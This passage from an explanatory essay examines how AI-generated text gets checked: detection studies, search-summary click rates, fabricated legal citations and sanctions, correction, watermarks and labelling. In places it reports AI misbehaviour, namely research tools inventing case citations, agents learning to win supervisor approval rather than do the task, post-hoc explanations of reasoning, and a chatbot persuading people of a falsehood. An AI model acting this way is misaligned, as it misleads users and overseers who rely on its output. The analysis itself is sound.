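| 4. Official and consultancy reports | Rarely | Several steps | A ministry or firm | Hours or days | Journalists and political opponents | Embarrassment, occasionally a court order | Up to a whole country | Thin |
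| 5. Journalism | Rarely | One or two steps | A reporter and a newspaper | Minutes to hours | Rivals and the people quoted | A correction, lost reputation | Thousands to millions | Good for American newspapers in 2025 |
| 6. Messages drafted for a named sender | Rarely | None, if the sender knows the facts | The sender | One question to the sender | A recipient with something at stake | Lost trust | Usually a few people | Mixed |
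| 7. Scientific papers and peer reviews | Sometimes | Close for a new result | Named authors, often anonymous reviewers | Days, or a repeat of the study | Rival researchers | Correction or retraction | Specialists, then whoever cites them | Thin, especially on reviews |
| 8. Court filings | Rarely, until someone looks up the cases | One step | A lawyer or a party | Minutes per case | The opponent and the judge | Fines, lost arguments, discipline | The parties and the judge | Good on penalties, poor on what courts miss |

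The ranking is based mostly on how likely somebody is to catch a false statement, and then on reach. Ranking mainly by reach would move journalism up to second. The position of agents' messages is the least certain, because little is known about how often they mislead anyone. Court filings have a long record of invented references because judges and opponents look for them, and that checking is why filings come last.

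A channel's rank also doesn't show whether a particular statement is true. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the summaries that Google now puts above many search results. The websites these summaries cited were on average more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results.

### Whether readers can tell

Most people can't reliably recognise generated text from its wording. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of authorship suspicions in Amazon reviews, collects earlier results. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, people judging whether self-descriptions were written by AI were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%, although the text came from GPT-3, now a very old model. By contrast, people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-written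 non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the phrases that gave it away.

Software can now detect AI-generated text that most readers miss. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that general-purpose models such as Claude Fable 5.2 detect AI text about as well as specialised detectors do. From a single text they can often name the company whose model wrote it, though they have more trouble with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A reader can therefore easily find out whether a leaflet sounds AI-generated but, judging by the earlier arithmetic on polish and style, this would tell her rather little about whether anyone had checked it.

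Readers who can't recognise generated text depend on writers to disclose it, but American newspapers rarely do. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of running a detector called Pangram on about 186,000 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector classed 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only 7 disclosed the use of AI, and 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on it.

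Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so its accuracy is worth checking. It flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1%) published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had just been released. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flags among the 186,000 newer articles would be wrong. But a rival detector agreed on only 78% of a sample that Pangram had classed as AI-written. Pangram also can't show what the AI did. It classed more than two fifths of the flagged articles as a mixture of human and AI writing, and in some of those a reporter may only have asked for help with style.

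The detector flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% in larger ones. Small local papers probably have fewer editors to catch a mistake, and perhaps fewer rivals with a reason to look for one. Russell and colleagues also found an article that seemed to be human-written but contained a quotation that seemed to be AI-generated. The person quoted had probably sent it to the reporter, who may not have known it was generated, so even a newspaper that bans AI entirely could print such a quotation.

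A newspaper that discloses its use of AI may lose readers' confidence. Russell and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew an AI had written it. An honest newspaper could therefore end up less trusted than one that uses AI just as much but doesn't disclose it.

The same study has some of the best evidence on text published under a well-known person's name. In The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces from the summer of 2025 and 0.7% of other articles. Many of the flagged pieces were by prominent guests, including senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates, while regular columnists' pieces were rarely flagged. Most flagged pieces mixed human and AI writing, so the guest may have supplied the argument and a model may have polished the prose.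 People read such a piece largely because of who signed it, but they can't tell which parts that person thought through.

It is unclear how readers would treat a sender they knew had used AI. Hancock and colleagues mention research in which people still blamed writers for spelling errors even when the writers had used a spellchecker. But in an early experiment with suggested replies, people whose conversations went badly held their partners less responsible when AI had been involved. If that is typical, a sender who admits using AI might lose some credibility but also escape some blame.

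### How often people open the sources

Most AI search summaries link to their sources, which makes them seem easy to check, but very few people follow the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* found that 88% of the summaries it collected cited at least three sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 10 of every 1,000 visits to a results page with an AI summary led to a click on one of the summary's sources.

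The true figure may be slightly higher. The researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, and they collected the summaries in April by rerunning the searches, so some may have differed from what people saw. But 1% is still very low, and well below the rate at which participants checked citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

People also clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary appeared, in 8% of visits compared with 15%. This doesn't show that the summary was the cause, because Google is more likely to show one for a question, and many questions have short answers. Agarwal and Sen (2026) address this problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* with a randomised experiment, in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group of them, the extension hid Google's summaries and moved the other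 results up to fill the gap.

On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries were hidden. The summaries cut these clicks by about 38%, which Agarwal (2026) later revised to 39.8%. Both groups reported finding information equally easily and thought the results were equally good.

Readers would have made many of the lost clicks to get an answer rather than to check one, but opening the page would still have shown them who wrote it, how old it was and what surrounded the sentence they wanted. A patient who opened the ministry's leaflet, for example, might notice that it cites no trial. With a summary, readers can stop at one sentence, and they seem not to feel that they have missed anything.

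*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google's summaries for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 of them (9%) cited no source. Longer, more complex and riskier questions were more likely to get a summary without sources, so links tended to be missing where patients would most need them. The other summaries cited 8.5 sources on average, and few patients would read that many. Reading some would be worthwhile, since Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims they checked.

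The evidence on chatbots is weaker because it is self-reported. The Decoder reports a survey in 27 markets in which 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Part of the gap arises because the 4% is a share of all respondents, including the many who never ask a chatbot for news. People who click through from chatbots are more likely than search users to be checking a fact or a source. This mildly encouraging result suggests that some users know when an answer needs checking.

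Google's AI summaries alone reach more than 2 billion people, according to a company figure cited by Xu and colleagues, who suggest that many readers may not realise a machine wrote them. According to the Reuters Institute, weekly use of generative AI in six markets rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. At this scale, even an error in one answer in a thousand could mislead more people than a leaflet could.

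### The same question through different products

A single row for chatbots hides large differences between products, and even between two ways of reaching the same product. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models from four companies to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about evolution and kinship, then drew unsupported conclusions about ethnic groups and migration. They ran the test between October 2025 and February 2026, through both the ordinary websites and the companies' APIs, which other software uses to send requests to a model.

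In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave the statement an average score of 75 through the API and 72 through the website. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15. By February, Grok's API score was still 75, but its website average had fallen to 5.5, with 13 of 15 attempts returning 0 and the other two returning 40 and 42. The drop looks more like a malfunction than a real assessment of the statement, because the zeros came without any reasoning and in one run the model answered 40 and then added a 0.

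Other products changed in less dramatic ways:

| Model and date | Through the API | Through the website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, late October 2025 | 25 | 33, ranging from 10 to 92 |
| Grok 4, two weeks later | 25 | 71 |
| GPT-4.1, November 2025 | 35 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, November 2025 | 25 | Refused all 15 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | 15 | 36 |

The models differed much less on two control statements. All of them rated a statement of scientific consensus near 100 and a refuted theory near 0, so their disagreement wasn't a sign that some models knew no biology. They disagreed about a claim that mixed sound science with a bad conclusion, as misleading public statements often do.

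Scarso and colleagues attribute the jump in Grok 4's website scores to an unannounced update. This is plausible, since Musk shared a post about changes to Grok's instructions at the time, but xAI published nothing to confirm it. The paper also overstates one result by describing the Fast versions' scores as two to five times those of every other model, when its own results include a Gemini model at 45 and slower versions of Grok above 50. The study used one misleading statement and asked only for a number, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its results are a poor guide to which chatbot to trust now.

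A test of a model may not apply to what the public sees. Researchers usually test through the API because it lets software repeat a question hundreds of times, while most people use the website. If a ministry official tells a fact-checker that "the AI confirmed it", she should ask which product he used, how he accessed it and on what day. If she repeats his question through another product or channel and gets a different answer, that doesn't show he lied.

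### An opponent who can't check

Unlike search users, people involved in a lawsuit normally have a motive to check claims, but that motive was missing in *Cojom v. Roblen*. A restaurant worker in Connecticut sued his former employer for unpaid wages. The owner, Viktor Berisha, didn't respond, so Judge Janet Hall ruled against him by default and, according to Law360, awarded the worker more than $214,000 in damages. Berisha then appeared without a lawyer and asked her to set the judgment aside.

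The worker's lawyer, David Stich, opposed this with a brief that cited nonexistent cases. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Sanctions Order* (2025), Hall looked for three cases supposedly from her own district while preparing her ruling and couldn't find them. Stich admitted that he had used an AI research tool, Descrybe.AI, for the first time and hadn't checked its citations. Recognising some of the cases had given him "a false sense of confidence" in the rest. Descrybe.AI's maker disputes that the tool produced the false citations, according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'*.

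Hall wrote that the danger was especially great because Berisha was representing himself, so there was no opposing lawyer to point out the false citations. She fined Stich $500, taking into account his clean record, his immediate admission and his promise to stop using AI in his practice. The false cases would probably have gone unnoticed if she hadn't looked them up herself.

Opposing lawyers don't always check citations either. The ABA Journal describes an opinion of 12 September in which a court noted that the opposing side seemed to have learned of fabricated citations only when the court raised them. In November, a Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked an opponent's nonexistent cases. In a January opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) says it found eight misused or misquoted authorities in a motion and then waited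 to see what the other side's lawyers would do. These courts evidently expect opponents to check. Until opponents do so routinely, readers shouldn't take a lack of objection to mean that a citation is sound.

Penalties vary so much that a writer could hardly predict them. On the same day, Stich filed a similar brief in another worker's case against the same restaurant, but in that case the defendants had lawyers. The brief attributed invented quotations to real decisions. A different judge imposed no fine, but told him to take three hours of training and publish something about what he had learned (U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, *Sanctions Order*). The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports a case in which a man representing himself had to pay $100 for each false citation. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes much harsher penalties in *Couvrette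 v. Wisnovsky*, which fell on the client as well as the lawyers and which the court itself considered extreme.

A fine may also be much smaller than the cost a false filing imposes on others. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes an Oklahoma man who represented himself and filed a motion citing fictitious cases. His opponents asked for $7,000 to cover reviewing and answering the motion, but the judge fined him $500.

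### When misleading pays

A simple model shows how the cost of writing, the chance of detection and the penalty fit together. Suppose someone gains g if a misleading statement goes undetected. Checkers detect it with probability p, and then she gains nothing and pays a penalty S. Writing it costs her c in either case. On average, misleading pays when

g(1 − p) > pS + c.

Solving for p gives the detection rate at which it stops paying:

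p = (g − c) / (g + S).

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 100 and a writing cost of 5, checkers must catch 5/110 of misleading statements, or about 4.5%, to deter the writer. If a language model cuts the writing cost to 0.1, they must catch 9.9/110, or 9%. If they still caught only 4.5%, the penalty would have to rise from 100 to about 208 to deter her.

Cheap writing may matter more for deceptions that previously weren't worth the trouble. If the gain is only 4 and writing costs 5, misleading loses money even if nobody checks. If writing costs 0.1, misleading is profitable as long as checkers catch fewer than 3.9/104, or 3.75%, of such statements. One false comment in a public consultation is probably worth very little to anyone, so the cost of writing it may once have been the main deterrent.

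A large volume of comments can also make invented commenters harder to detect. If an agency has time to contact 100 commenters, it can reach one in five when 500 people write in, but only one in 200 when it receives 20,000 comments. The agency could still protect its decision by contacting a random sample, since several denials among 100 people would cast doubt on the whole batch, but most individual senders would go undetected.

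When there is no penalty (S = 0), detection has to be almost certain to deter misleading claims. With a gain of 10 and a writing cost of 0.1, misleading people is worthwhile until checkers catch 99% of the false claims. An anonymous website that can reopen under another name is roughly in this position. Stronger penalties would help only if someone could find its owner.

The model assumes a calculating deceiver who knows the odds. Nothing in the order suggests that Stich was one, and carelessness needs a slightly different sum. Suppose that checking a brief's citations takes $600 worth of a lawyer's time, that 10% of unchecked briefs contain a false citation, and that courts notice half of those. With a fine of $500, a lawyer who skips the check risks an average of

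0.10 × 0.50 × $500 = $25.

The fine would have to reach $12,000 before it alone made checking worthwhile. Apart from the $500 fine, these figures are invented, and a real lawyer could also lose clients and reputation. Most lawyers presumably check because they think they should. But the calculation suggests that a $500 fine alone does little to encourage checking, and that publicity and professional discipline probably do more.

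Courts may be raising the expected penalty. Three days after Stich's hearing, the *Notice to Counsel and Litigants Regarding AI-Assisted Research* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut announced a "no-tolerance policy" for briefs containing invented legal propositions or serious misstatements of the law, whether or not AI helped to write them. The policy also covers people representing themselves. Such filings will "often", but not always, lead to sanctions, so the outcome still depends heavily on the judge.

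### Where the evidence is thin

The evidence on consultations and on official and consultancy reports consists mainly of scandals, such as those over California's air-quality rules and the health department's footnotes. People learned of these scandals because a journalist or an opposing lawyer investigated, so we can't tell from them whether such problems are rare or mostly go unnoticed.

Scientific papers have a different weakness, because a model may have produced the data as well as the prose. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined papers in eight leading social science journals whose authors used language models to make measurements. For instance, a model might label thousands of documents or answer a survey in place of people. These measurements were often central to the papers' findings, but checks on them were inconsistent and limited. A reader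 who sees a percentage in such a journal would naturally assume that somebody had compared the model's labels with human ones. Unlike a leaflet, a paper has a methods section where she can check. Evidence about AI-written peer reviews is harder to find, partly because journals often keep reviews confidential.

Messages between AI agents are the newest channel and the hardest to judge. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, and it may pass its results to other agents before a person sees anything. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google expect people to rely increasingly on agents that consult other agents, and warn that human review of this work could decline. Although this is a forecast, passing results between agents already resembles the leaflet's chain with most of the people removed.

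One experiment suggests that models can too readily believe a source they already trust. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues used the party game Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly wolves who try to make the villagers suspect each other. They showed 40 open-weight model configurations the record of a game, then a message in which one player accused another, and asked how much the message changed their suspicions on a scale from −3 to +3. When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf.

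This is somewhat more reasonable than it sounds, because the models didn't know who the wolves were, and a good player might also follow someone who had seemed reliable. Larger models were better at resisting wolves they already distrusted. The study covered one game and left out the leading closed models, so it is weak evidence about the agents that companies use for real work. It does suggest that an early mistake about whom to trust could lead a model to accept false messages later.

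Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that the problem gets worse as chains of agents grow longer. An agent that succeeds by winning approval learns what its supervisor will accept, which isn't quite the same as learning to do the task well. If the supervisor is another agent with the same aim, the errors add up. Lumbroso illustrates the argument mainly with his own projects and doesn't measure how fast errors grow.

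He also distinguishes passing on an approval from passing on a reason. Suppose one agent reads the trial report and tells a second that the claim about home monitoring is "verified", and the second tells a third, which writes the leaflet. The third agent can only trust the word or reject it. If the first had written "verified for patients over 75, because the trial enrolled nobody younger", the third agent and the official who later reads the record could both check the draft against that limit.

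## Repairing a breach and making text easier to check

The leaflet may have been in clinics for months before somebody notices that it lacks an age limit. The ministry has to correct the text, tell the people who relied on it, find the claims that depend on it and record who failed to check. Readers have to decide how far to trust the ministry from now on.

### Correcting the text and telling its readers

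The corrected leaflet should limit the claim to the patients and the six months that the trial covered. It should add that deaths did not differ between the groups and that the manufacturer paid for the trial. It should also quote the old sentence and explain what was wrong with it. A silent edit would help new readers, but a patient who had read the old version would have no reason to look again.

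The ministry might reply that it was honest, because it believed the sentence when publishing it. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Honest but Wrong*, examine this defence with a formal model. In their example, a legal assistant relies on an outdated rule and tells a client she has 30 days to appeal, then learns that the limit is only 15. They prove that a duty to say only what one believes never requires the assistant to retract, because it applies only at the moment of speaking. They therefore add a duty of "persistent honesty", which forbids a speaker to leave someone believing what the speaker no longer believes.

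They also consider a moral theory that looks only at consequences, which would require the retraction while the client can still appeal but not after the deadline, when it can no longer prevent the harm. This result depends on having only one client and one possible harm. A leaflet has many readers, so a correction that comes too late for a patient who has already bought a device can still help later readers.

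Sending a correction doesn't show that anyone received it. Moldoveanu and Baum point out that when A emails B, A doesn't know that B has the information until B replies. The ministry should therefore ask each clinic to confirm that it has replaced the old leaflets, and ask the council what it has done about any plans based on them. The ministry can't contact every patient, but it can put a notice where the leaflets used to be.

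### Tracing what others built on the claim

The earlier map traced the claim from the leaflet back to the trial. The checker now traces it forward by listing the documents that used it and asking whether each one's conclusion would stand without it. The council's plan to buy devices for patients in their sixties would no longer be justified unless the council has other evidence. A plan limited to heart-failure patients over 75 might still be justified, but with a less confident estimate of the benefit.

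This is hard when later writers have reworded the claim or dropped its source. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) discusses the same problem in networks of AI agents, namely whether anyone can reconstruct a text's origin, versions and changes after agents have copied, summarised and reused it. The ministry can at least search for its old wording and ask the organisations it supplied.

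A correction can itself spread an error, though publishers can contain it. In June 2023, in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge penalised lawyers who had cited invented cases. He attached a copy of one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling, with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both took in the full text and added links to the cases it cited, which led to other fake cases. Within days they had replaced the text with a picture of the fake case and added disclaimers.

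Three years later, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer. Courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 by Westlaw's. The repair seems to have worked, but it had unusual advantages. The case was famous, and two companies controlled the databases that most lawyers use, whereas nobody controls all the websites that might have copied a leaflet.

Even those databases don't flag everything. In early June 2026, Lexis had warnings on 889 decisions that discussed suspected AI fabrications, and Westlaw had them on 797. The two databases may define such decisions differently, but the lack of a warning in either one doesn't guarantee that a decision contains no invented citations.

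### Recording the failure and judging the source

The record of who failed to check should include what each person had available, what they were supposed to do and what they did. The ministry can learn what to change from "The official approved the model's summary without opening the consultants' report", but not from "human error". The record should also cover whoever designed the process.

Moldoveanu and Baum's distinction between integrity and competence helps the checker decide what to conclude about the ministry from the fault. If the official never saw the age limit, the fault is one of competence, and she should be more careful with the ministry's other summaries. If he saw it and removed it to make the leaflet more persuasive, the fault is one of integrity, and she has reason to doubt even statements the ministry wrote without a model. The ministry's response is also evidence. The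 philosopher Levy notes that retracting a scientific paper is sometimes a sign of scrupulous honesty.

She can roughly estimate how much to trust the ministry. Suppose that a careful ministry overstates its claims in 2% of its leaflets and a careless one in 20%, and that she was 80% sure this one was careful. Finding one overstated leaflet lowers her confidence to about 29%. If she then checks ten other leaflets at random and finds no overstatement, it rises to about 75%. The figures are invented, but they show why she should check more of the ministry's work before she either forgives it or stops trusting it.

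### Making breaches discoverable

All this depends on somebody finding the fault. Moldoveanu and Baum's 2026 paper proposes mechanisms for auditing and redressing breaches of trust that arise when someone undermines the "auditability of inferential chains". A writer can do this kind of harm by making it impossible to follow how a claim was reached, even if the claim is true. Examples include writing "studies show" without naming the studies, and deleting the draft that came between the consultants' report and the leaflet.

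Their framework combines epinets, which record who knows what, with Brandom's account of what speakers commit themselves to. For the leaflet, the record of each link would list what the person asserted, what entitled them to assert it, and what they knew about the earlier links. The official's entry might read "Asserted that monitoring helps patients in general; relied on the model's summary; did not know the ages of the patients in the trial." A checker could see at once that the entitlement is narrower than the assertion. Filling in the record would be demanding, and a dishonest official could falsify his entry. But he would then have made a specific false statement that the consultants' report could expose.

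Several less ambitious measures are already in use or under development. A good result means different things for different measures, and most would not have caught the leaflet's main fault.

| Measure | What a good result shows | Would it have caught the missing age limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed duty to verify | A named person has vouched for a check | Only if that person compared the leaflet with the trial |
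| Automated citation check | The references exist and, less reliably, say what the author claims | Possibly, if the leaflet cited the trial and the tool could read it |
| Link from each claim to its evidence | Where the author says the claim came from | No, but a reader who followed the link could |
| Watermark or provenance mark | Which system probably wrote the text, or who issued the file | No |
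| Disclosure of AI use | The author admits using AI | No, though it might prompt the right question |

### A duty to verify

In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules (No. SC2026-0673). Filings must now include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's quotation of the amendment. Lawyers already had a duty to check their citations, so the main change is that they must now say they did. A lawyer who files without checking therefore makes a false statement about his own conduct, which is harder to excuse than a mistake about a case.

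The quoted words most clearly cover invented cases and wrong quotations, and it is less clear whether they cover a real case that is quoted correctly but doesn't support the argument. If a ministry adopted a similar rule, it should require signatories to name the document they compared with the text, for example "I compared this leaflet with the trial report." A statement that the sources exist would not be enough, because the official in the hypothetical example could have honestly signed one.

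### Checking citations with software

A program can do some of this checking before a person signs. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a Princeton study by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, tested five models on 1,300 excerpts. Most came from real appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI, and the researchers planted errors in them. The best system, GPT-5 working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web repeatedly before answering, caught 82.8% of the faulty citations. That was nearly 20 percentage points more than GPT-5 caught without those searches.

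| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The case name and the citation don't match | 97.1% |
| A real case doesn't support the stated point | 84.0% |
| The quotation isn't exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The last figure is low because free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a better model wouldn't help much. Likewise, no outside program, however capable, can compare the leaflet with the consultants' report if that report is unpublished.

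The 84% is more encouraging, because misdescribed sources are the errors people most easily miss. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones lawyers make, and trial reports differ from court opinions. GPT-5 is also old now, so current models may well do better.

These percentages also don't include how often the system flags correct citations, which matters a great deal when most citations are sound. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of correct citations. If 1% of 1,000 citations are faulty, it will catch about 8 of those 10 and raise about 50 false alarms, so only 14% of its warnings will be right. If 6.57% are faulty, the rate Liu and colleagues found when GPT-5.1 answered legal drafting prompts, about 54% of its warnings will be right. In either case a person has to check the flagged citations, which is still much less work than checking all 1,000.

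Besides planted errors, the program caught more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, including a volume number of 216 that should have been 276. These mistakes were small, but opposing lawyers and judges had had years to notice them. This is good evidence that a model can help a careful reader find errors, at least when the reader can confirm each one by opening the source.

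### Linking each claim to its evidence

If the leaflet had linked its sentence to the trial report, a patient could have found the age limit herself. A link like this is more useful than a list of references at the end because it shows which document is supposed to support which sentence. It should lead to the relevant passage of the report. A link to the model's summary would not have helped her, because the summary agreed with the leaflet.

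Some researchers want software to issue a certificate with generated text, recording the evidence and the tests behind it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) acknowledges that every certificate depends on the judgement of some model or person, and that a system can produce a well-supported falsehood if someone has tampered with the documents it searches. The paper claims only that certificates turn made-up claims into "named, localized, reproducible events". That would still help with repair, because the ministry could find the step that dropped the age limit and run it again. The evidence that certificates work is preliminary. One of the paper's pilots used 64 queries and had a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the paper leaves tests in law and medicine to future work.

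### Watermarks and provenance marks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text. In a simple version, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two equal groups, "green" and "red", and the model slightly favours green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone who knows the rule can detect it by counting the green words. In ordinary text of n words, about n/2 should be green, with a standard deviation of √n/2. If 130 words out of 200 are green, that is 30 more than expected, or about 4.2 standard deviations. An excess at least that large would occur by chance in about one text in 90,000.

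Rewriting weakens the pattern. If an editor replaces half of those 200 words without regard to colour, the expected number of green words falls to 115. About one in 50 ordinary texts would have at least that many by chance. The pattern is also harder to detect in short texts. The leaflet's claim, "Home monitoring is a proven way of keeping patients out of hospital", has 12 words. At the original text's rate, about 8 would be green, and nearly a fifth of human sentences of that length would have at least as many.

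A provenance mark is a digitally signed record that the publisher attaches to a file. Software can use it to confirm who signed the record and whether anyone has changed the file since. This would expose a forged ministry leaflet, but it wouldn't help with the real one, which the ministry did publish. The record is also lost when somebody copies the sentence into a newsletter.

Neither mark shows whether the claim is true. A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text either, because the writer may have used a model that doesn't add one.

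### Labels and the cost of honesty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover standard editing help or changes that leave the user's meaning substantially intact. Organisations that use AI to generate or alter text must also disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

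The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market by the start date until 2 February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. The Parliament and the Council could change the proposed deadline, so the current consolidated Act is the place to check when the duty applies to older systems.

The exception for reviewed text makes sense, because a responsible editor is more useful to a reader than a label. But it makes the absence of a label hard to interpret. An unlabelled leaflet may contain no AI text, AI text that somebody compared with the trial, or AI text that an official glanced at before approving it. Regulators and courts will have to settle whether a glance counts as human review.

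Honest users also lose trust when they disclose that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who said nothing about it. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But trust fell further when a third party revealed the use of AI than when users disclosed it themselves. A calculating writer would therefore stay silent unless exposure was fairly likely. If, for example, disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 15, a writer who stays silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds.

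Experiments on first impressions can't show what happens once nearly everybody discloses AI use, and the penalty may shrink as labels become ordinary. More informative labels might also help. Icard and colleagues write that they used Claude Opus 5.5 "solely to edit the text and correct its phrasing" and that they take full responsibility for the paper. Unlike "Made with the help of AI", this statement identifies the model, what it did and who is responsible for mistakes, though readers have to trust that the model did nothing else.

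### What a trustworthy AI system should be able to show

The measures described so far mostly concern finished text. In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues at Google proposed a framework that requires competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour from the AI agents that find, judge and pass on information.

Competence includes telling established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse. It also includes keeping up with change and revising related beliefs. An agent that learns there is a new pope should update its other beliefs about the Church's positions, and one that learns the trial excluded people under 75 should reconsider everything it concluded from the leaflet. The agent should also be able to judge other agents and inspect the whole "supply chain" of a claim. If a signature in the chain is broken, it should refuse to use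 the information or warn the user.

Falsifiability means that others can find out where an agent went wrong. On request, the agent should explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted its sources and how it weighed conflicting evidence. It should also say what would make the conclusion fail. The ministry's sentence came with no such condition. For home monitoring, a good one might be "This would no longer hold if a larger trial found no difference in admissions."

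An agent's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models' explanations can be plausible stories for answers already reached. A checker should therefore use the trail as a list of places to look. If the agent cites page 12 of the trial report, she can read that page herself, even if the agent's explanation doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

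The virtues are truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge and willingness to revise. The framework defines them by behaviour, so testers don't first have to settle whether a model has beliefs. These requirements are sensible, but the paper doesn't show that any system meets them. Even if a system met them all, an official could still delete the caveats from its output.

### One central checker or many rivals

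If such agents worked well, a platform could have one check everything it publishes, probably at an affordable cost. Forethought's *Design Sketches* estimates that a good model could check a social media post for 1 to 10 cents, which is at most 0.002 cents per reader for a post with 5,000 readers. Forethought thinks the harder problems are getting people to adopt such a tool and getting them to trust good versions without also trusting distorted ones.

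*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against putting an AI in charge at all. Its designers can't know that its verdicts are right unless they know that the process behind them is reliable, and they can't know that without already knowing which verdicts are right. Deferring to expert consensus doesn't solve this problem, because experts change their minds, sometimes agree for practical reasons, and agree least about hard, contested questions.

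The paper favours competition among human intermediaries, such as newspapers, podcasts and civic groups, with AI as just one voice among them. These intermediaries know what worries their particular audiences. A heart patients' charity, for instance, might realise that its members care more about living longer than about avoiding hospital, and ask the ministry about deaths. Rival intermediaries can also explain to an audience why a claim is wrong, while a system that removes the claim leaves people wondering what it was.

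The paper describes a "symmetry problem" in which bad intermediaries can win an audience's trust in the same ways as good ones. It argues that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that pretending to have one would be worse. This is a serious weakness for a reader who follows only one intermediary. Competition between intermediaries also can't catch errors in a leaflet that no rival reads, and it helps less than it appears to if the rivals all consult the same model.

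The circularity is also less of a problem for some questions than for others. Both sides can consult a document to check whether a court case exists or whether a trial enrolled anyone under 75. Designers can test a program on such questions without first settling what is true about medicine. No document settles whether the word "proven" is misleading, and the case for human argument is much stronger there. It therefore seems reasonable to let programs flag checkable faults everywhere, publish the reasons for each flag, and leave people to argue about what to do. Most of the paper's objections are to AI that removes or demotes speech, and they have little force against a tool that only points readers to possible faults.

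Chatbots can also argue people out of false beliefs. In one experiment, surveys showed that people believed less in conspiracy theories after talking to a chatbot called DebunkBot than before. But Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, warn that most such studies measure only short-term changes. In the DebunkBot transcripts, those most invested in a theory often resisted, and some thought the chatbot gullible. One said that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth".

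Wardle and colleagues also point out that people may change their minds because they defer to the machine. If so, they haven't become any better at finding errors, and a chatbot arguing for a falsehood might persuade them just as easily, as GPT-4o did in the experiment on conspiracy theories described earlier. A model gives a reader more lasting help when it shows her the line in the trial report that contradicts the leaflet.

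### Why not simply trust less?

Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, argues that distrusting everything would destroy much of what people know. Scientists can check only a tiny part of the work they rely on, and checking leaves them less time to build on it. In Levy's view, trust can survive epistemic vigilance that runs in the background, but not deliberate suspicion, which tends to spread.

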